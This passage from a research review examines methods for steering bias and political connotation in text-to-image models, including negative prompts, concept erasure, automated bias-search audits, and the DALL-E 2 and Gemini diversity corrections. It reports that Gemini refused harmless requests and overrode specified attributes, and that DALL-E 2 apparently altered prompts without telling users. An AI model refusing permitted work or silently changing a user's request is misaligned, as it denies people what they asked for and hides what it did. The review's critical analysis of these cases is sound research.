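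*How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* (Brack, Katakol and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a before-and-after test. The team used several captioning models and styles to produce more than 39 million captions for a million LAION images. Changing the mix of captions significantly shifted the biases in the output of the generators they trained. Recaptioning could plausibly change political connotations too, but the study does not show whether "immigrant" or "protest" would become more or less loaded.

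No published study seems to have measured a generator's political connotations before and after recaptioning. This could be done with an existing method. Segalis and colleagues already trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on the same 10 million photos, one with alt text and one with new captions. Giving both versions prompts such as "an immigrant", "a protest" and "a street in Baghdad", hundreds of times each, would show whether the new captions changed the share of images showing fences, clashes or soldiers. A third version, trained on captions from a model that was also given the alt text, would show how much of the alt text's slant remained after recaptioning. The prompts should include both short and detailed ones, because the gains from recaptioning depend heavily on prompt length.

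## Steering the model when it generates

Filtering and recaptioning change what a model learns, so they require retraining the model. Steering changes the output of an already trained model. Most steering methods act while the model generates an image. Some edit the model's weights beforehand, but they need only a list of words, not a new dataset. Nearly all published tests concern gender, race, nudity, artistic styles or ordinary objects, and political connotations may respond differently.

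### Subtracting a second prompt

Many programs let users type a negative prompt, which describes what should not appear. It takes the place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

guided prediction = ε(x, n) + w [ε(x, c) − ε(x, n)]

Each step then moves towards the prompt c and away from the negative prompt n. In the idealised theory, the pictures follow a distribution proportional to

p(x | c)ʷ / p(x | n)ʷ⁻¹

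In the invented case of "a street in Baghdad", soldiers appear in 20% of the training images for "Baghdad", and ordinary guidance at w = 2 raises their share to 86%. Suppose 90% of war images show soldiers and a user adds the negative prompt "war". The odds of soldiers become (0.2² / 0.9) to (0.8² / 0.1), so soldiers appear in fewer than 1% of the pictures.

The subtraction also affects everything else that war images have in common. Suppose men appear in 50% of all images, 60% of the Baghdad images and 80% of the war images. Ordinary guidance would put men in 69% of the generated pictures, and the negative prompt would cut that to 36%, even though the user only wanted a peaceful street.

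Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, tried to make the subtraction more selective:

guided prediction = ε(x, ∅) + w [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅) − μ (ε(x, u) − ε(x, ∅))]

Here u is a list of unwanted content, including "violence", "nudity" and "weapons". The multiplier μ is zero for parts of the prediction where the prompt does not seem to lead towards that content, so those parts stay unchanged. Most settings also apply no correction in the first few steps, which lets the layout of the picture form first.

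The researchers collected 4,703 prompts written by real users and made ten pictures from each. Two classifiers rated 39% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures as inappropriate. A negative prompt reduced this to 18%, and the new method reduced it to 29% at its weakest setting and 9% at its strongest. The classifiers also flag close to 9% of harmless pictures, so the strongest setting may have removed nearly all the unwanted content. An automatic test found toxic language in only 1.5% of the prompts, so a list of banned words would have missed most of those that led to inappropriate pictures.

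They also tested a connotation directly by giving the model the word "body" with the name of each of 50 countries. More than 75% of the pictures for Japan showed nudity, compared with an average of 35%. With strong steering, the figures fell to 12% for Japan and 9% on average. Countries with high rates before the correction still tended to have higher rates after it (a rank correlation of 0.52), so the method made nudity rarer everywhere without fully removing its association with particular nationalities.

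Schramowski and colleagues also report that people slightly preferred the steered pictures. But their figure of about 63% counts steered pictures that looked as good as the original along with those that looked better, so it can't establish a preference without the number of ties.

### Steering by coin toss

A subtraction can make something rarer, but it can't produce a chosen mix. For that, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, add a term that points from one description to another. In simplified form:

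guided prediction = ε(x, ∅) + w [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)] + s [ε(x, a) − ε(x, b)]

For each picture, the program randomly sets a to "female person" and b to "male person", or the reverse. The odds are even, but they could be weighted to give a 70:30 split instead. The extra term uses semantic guidance, an editing technique that can change one feature while leaving most of the picture alone.

The researchers generated 250 images for each of about 150 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They grouped the occupations by whether LAION-5B shows mostly women or mostly men in them. After steering, the median share of women in each group was between 46% and 54%, though some individual occupations stayed further from an even split.

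The result depends on the wording. Other descriptions of the two genders worked less well, and instructions for non-binary people gave unstable results. Every test prompt was also "A photo of the face of a" followed by an occupation, which leaves little room for the setting, clothes and other people that might bring a stereotype back.

### Editing the weights

An image model reads its prompt through cross-attention layers. In each of these, a matrix W turns a word's embedding c into values that influence parts of the picture. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change W so that chosen words produce different values. Their method minimises

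Σ ‖W c − v*‖² (over the words to edit) + Σ ‖W c − W₀ c‖² (over the words to keep)

where W₀ is the original matrix and v* is the new target for an edited word. The first sum pulls the edited words towards their targets, and the second holds the other words in place. The best W has an exact formula, so a computer can find it in under a minute:

W = (Σ v* cᵀ + Σ W₀ c cᵀ) (Σ c cᵀ)⁻¹

The first two sums cover the edited and kept words respectively, and the last covers both.

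The choice of target determines what the edit does. To erase an artist's style, the researchers give the artist's name the values of the word "art". To tone down "nudity", they use the values of an empty prompt. To rebalance "doctor", they add the embeddings of "male" and "female" in adjustable amounts:

v* = W₀ (c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂)

The program generates images of people in an occupation, such as doctors, uses CLIP to count the women and men, adjusts the size of its edits and repeats. Once the proportions are within 5 percentage points of the target, the program adds the occupation to the list of words to preserve, so that later edits don't change it.

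For 35 occupations, the average gap from an even gender split fell from 0.67 to 0.22, where 0 is even and 1 means that only one gender appears. This is equivalent to going from about 84:16 to 61:39. CLIP both guided the adjustments and measured the result, so any mistakes it makes about gender would affect both.

Erasure seemed to have almost no side effects in the same study. The researchers erased ten kinds of object one at a time, and a classifier then recognised the erased object in 3% of pictures, down from 78%. For the other nine objects, the recognition rate went from 78% to 80%.

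Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found far more damage with a harder test. They tested six erasure methods, including unified concept editing, on 5,056 prompts for objects of different sizes, colours and materials. The models drew the objects they were supposed to keep in about 92% of cases before the edits, but in only 53% to 68% afterwards. Unified concept editing did best, at about 67%. Concepts close to the erased one were affected most. For example, erasing "red car" also affected "red bus". Features could also move to other objects. After one method erased "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant produced a blue plant.

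The two results probably differ because the ten objects in the first test, such as a church and a golf ball, have little in common. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also finds that erasure degrades concepts it should leave alone. Erased concepts can resurface, so an audit has to test more than the exact words a developer removed. One newer method, *Empty SPACE* (2026), builds on unified concept editing but produces a sparse matrix, in which many of the weights are zero.

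Erasure is often the wrong way to remove a connotation. If a developer erased border fences from a model, an illustrator could not use it to generate one for an article about fences. Immigrants and fences are both legitimate subjects, and the problem is how often the word "immigrant" in a prompt produces a fence in the image.

An older method, TIME, edits the link between a phrase and what the model draws by default. It can make "a pack of roses" produce blue roses by moving the model's values for that phrase towards those for "a pack of blue roses". A developer could similarly move "an immigrant" towards "an immigrant at home", but if the edit were too strong, it would only replace one default picture with another.

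### Switching off features in newer models

Many of these methods date from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. For more recent generators, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, replace a layer that carries information from the text encoder to the image model. The replacement, a transcoder, learns to give nearly the same output in two steps:

z = TopK(W₁x + b₁)  
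y = W₂z + b₂

The input x comes from the text encoder, and z is a longer list of features. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Because few features are active at once, each tends to stand for something more specific. The researchers find the features that respond to an unwanted concept and disable them. The transcoder trains on prompts alone, so training takes little compute even for a very large generator.

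They tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Infinity, which is not a diffusion model. On FLUX.1, it removed artistic styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than earlier methods. The experiments covered styles and objects but not social or political associations.

In principle, this could be more precise than erasure. If "immigrant" activated a feature for fences, a developer could disable that feature only when the prompt didn't mention a fence. But the image model comes after this layer, and if it has learned to draw fences for the word "immigrant", there may be no separate fence feature to switch off.

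### Prompts outside the tuning set

A correction can work on the prompts a developer used to tune it and fail on others. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, looked for such failures automatically. A language model writes a prompt one token at a time, under instructions not to mention gender. A classifier reads the image generator's internal activations and estimates how likely the picture is to show, for example, a man. The program favours prompts with a high value of

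log P(prompt) + λ log P(man | prompt)

The first term rewards natural wording, and the second rewards prompts that lead to pictures of men. A larger λ gives the second term more weight.

The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two corrected versions of it. One used the method from *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023), which trains a model towards any mix of people the user chooses. The other used DiffLens, which adjusts the model's internal features during generation. The table gives the percentage of pictures that showed men.

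| Source of the prompts | Original model | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard list of occupations | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model, asked for a photo of a person | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model, told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Automated search | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The second row is probably the closest to everyday use. In that row, fine-tuning about halved the distance from an even split, so it carried over only partly to new prompts. DiffLens overcorrected on the standard list, where fewer than a third of the pictures showed men.

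The last row comes from a deliberate search for bad cases, so it doesn't measure how often users would encounter them. Some of its prompts are also in odd English, such as one describing an engineer with "transpherist specs". GPT-5 gave prompts from the strongest search in the main tests a plausibility score of 2.6, compared with 3.8 for the standard prompts.

For race, ordinary prompts were enough to expose the problem. The fine-tuned model was meant to show each of four racial groups in 25% of its pictures. White people appeared in 28% of its pictures for the standard occupations but in 48% for the language model's plain prompts. The search reached only 40% when it aimed for white people.

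Adding a few descriptive words to a prompt can greatly change the share of men in the images. In one example, adding "with intense focus" raised the share of men among scientists from 65% to 95%. Gandikota and colleagues similarly found men in 50% of pictures of "a person" and 88% of those of "a successful person". A developer who corrects the gender balance for nouns such as "scientist" may therefore leave the bias from descriptive words in place.

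The search was less useful on newer models. With FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, prompts from a language model told only to favour men produced 81% and 79% men, while the search reached at most 68% and 71%. An auditor of those models could skip the search and ask a language model for such prompts.

Plitsis and colleagues also tested a possible remedy by training the fine-tuned model further on prompts from the search. On strongly biased prompts, the share of men was then 47%, compared with 71% after the same amount of extra training on the standard occupations. On plain prompts, the shares were 45% and 57%. This small experiment suggests that part of the failure came from too narrow a set of training prompts, which a developer can fix.

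### New stereotypes in place of old ones

de Groote and Riccio, in *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, watched ten artists try to correct Stable Diffusion 3 with words alone. Each artist chose a subject that the model seemed likely to stereotype and could make up to ten pictures. One asked for a female AI researcher and kept getting white women who looked like models. When the artist added "Japanese" to the prompt, the bright office became dark, as if the researcher were working late into the night.

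The study calls this a secondary bias, a stereotype that appears when someone tries to remove another. Another artist asked for a picture of a tired café owner at the end of a long shift. When the prompt described the woman as blonde, the pictures often showed her smiling and posing, but when it described her as Gambian or Latin American, she looked serious and busy. In this case, the blonde woman's smile was the error, because the pictures of the Gambian and Latin American women followed the prompt more closely.

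With so few pictures, a dark window or a smile could be due to chance. Comparing two hundred pictures made with "Japanese" in the prompt to two hundred made without it would show whether the word changes the lighting. The interviews are more useful for finding associations nobody had thought to count, since an audit of race and gender would count the picture of the Japanese researcher as a success.

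Some attempts to exclude a feature failed altogether. One artist wrote "No white person" and "No glasses", but white people and glasses kept appearing. The study groups exclusions typed into the main prompt with those typed into the negative-prompt field, although the two work differently. In the main prompt, "no glasses" still puts "glasses" into the embedding and can make glasses more likely. The failures are therefore weak evidence of how well negative guidance works.

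The evidence that developers' own corrections create new stereotypes is weaker. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares Stable Diffusion XL, which has few safeguards, with DALL-E 3, whose developer filters the training data, rewrites prompts and tries to diversify the people shown. The researchers asked both models for pictures of people with depression, anxiety disorders and bipolar disorder. Three raters compared pairs of pictures, one from each model, and chose DALL-E 3's as the more negative in 66 of 93 judgements.

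An automatic method ranked the two models in the opposite order from the raters. One program described each picture's mood and another scored the description. By this measure, 99% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures were negative, compared with 88% of DALL-E 3's. The method often missed things the raters could see, such as a lone figure in a dim room.

Tian and colleagues suggest that heavier mitigation may have amplified the stereotypes by adding details. But the two systems also differ in training data, captions and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of mitigation. DALL-E 3's rewriter is a plausible source of the dim rooms, and reading its revised prompts would test this directly.

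They also claim that DALL-E 3 widened the gap between mental disorders and physical or sensory disabilities, but their own ratings don't support this. Raters who compared the two kinds of disability chose the mental disorder as more negative in 96% of cases for Stable Diffusion XL and 85% for DALL-E 3. If anything, the gap was smaller in the system with more mitigation.

### Corrections that override the request

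A correction should apply only to what the user has left open. Fair Diffusion, for example, can use a lookup table to recognise prompts that need steering. If the table matches "firefighter" and has no exception for prompts that specify a gender, the random choice of gender would steer about half the pictures for "a male firefighter" towards women.

In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a correction for DALL-E 2 that applied to prompts for pictures of people only when they gave no race or gender, such as "firefighter". The company announced that these pictures would better reflect the diversity of the world's population. It reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This figure is based on users' impressions and doesn't measure how closely the pictures matched the world's population. According to a news report in the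 AI Incident Database, researchers noticed that the system seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to prompts without telling users.

A prompt can also settle race or gender without naming it. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's pictures of people after Gemini drew historical figures, including German soldiers of the Second World War, with implausible ethnicities. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, publicly gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for cases that clearly shouldn't show one. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. He wrote that a user who asks for a person of a particular ethnicity, or for people in a historical setting, should get what they ask for. Google began restoring the feature in August 2024.

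The episode reached US policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It cites as an example an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers. The order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to include both principles in their contracts.

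The order covers only what the government buys, and only models that produce text. A stand-alone image generator therefore appears to fall outside it, but a chatbot that also makes pictures may be covered. A vendor would probably find a visible diversity setting easier to defend under these rules than a hidden addition to the prompt, but the order includes no method for measuring whether a picture is neutral.

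### Why political tone is harder to steer

Methods that rebalance the people in generated pictures aim for a set proportion. Shen and colleagues can train a model to draw 75% young people and 25% old ones, and *FairGen* (2025) describes a way to guide pictures towards any preset mix, leaving the choice of a fair mix to others. People may disagree about whether half of all doctors in pictures should be women, but the target is clear. It is much less clear what it would mean for 30% of pictures of immigrants to look threatening.

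The program also needs a way to measure whether it has reached the target. A classifier's gender labels match most viewers' judgments most of the time, but viewers disagree about political tone, as Republicans and Democrats did about pictures of immigration in Gasparyan and Sirotkina's survey. A program tuned to one party's ratings would stop adjusting at images that looked slanted to the other.

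The steering direction can also be hard to put into words. Friedrich and colleagues note that their method works only for biases that someone can describe, in words or with images, and that their definition of fairness assumes that attributes can be measured and separated. A gender edit can leave most of a firefighter's picture unchanged, but a threatening tone may come from the light, the camera angle, the size of the crowd and people's expressions all at once.

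The words used for steering may also carry stereotypes. When Elhosary added "hopeful" to a DALL-E 3 prompt about a poor family, the family became lighter-skinned. If that association is common, steering pictures of poverty towards "hopeful" would change the race of the people in them. Subtracting "threatening" from pictures of immigrants could similarly remove young men, even those doing nothing threatening.

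Choosing the slant at random doesn't solve the problem either. It could make half the pictures of immigration admiring and half alarming, which would balance the set, but each user would still get a picture that takes a side. Gender is different, because a picture of a doctor can show a woman without taking a side.

Steering should work better on visible things that contribute to the tone, such as fences, soldiers and ruins, because a program can count them. The developer would still have to choose how often they should appear and check what replaces them, since a model that stops drawing fences might draw crowded boats instead.

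None of the steering studies described here tested political prompts. In a useful experiment, researchers would generate several hundred pictures each of "an immigrant", "a protest" and "a street in Baghdad" in three ways: without steering, with concrete objects subtracted, and with a word like "threatening" subtracted. They could count the objects and the kinds of people shown, and ask viewers from different political groups to rate the pictures. They should also include prompts that ask for a fence or a soldier, to check that the model still shows them when users ask.
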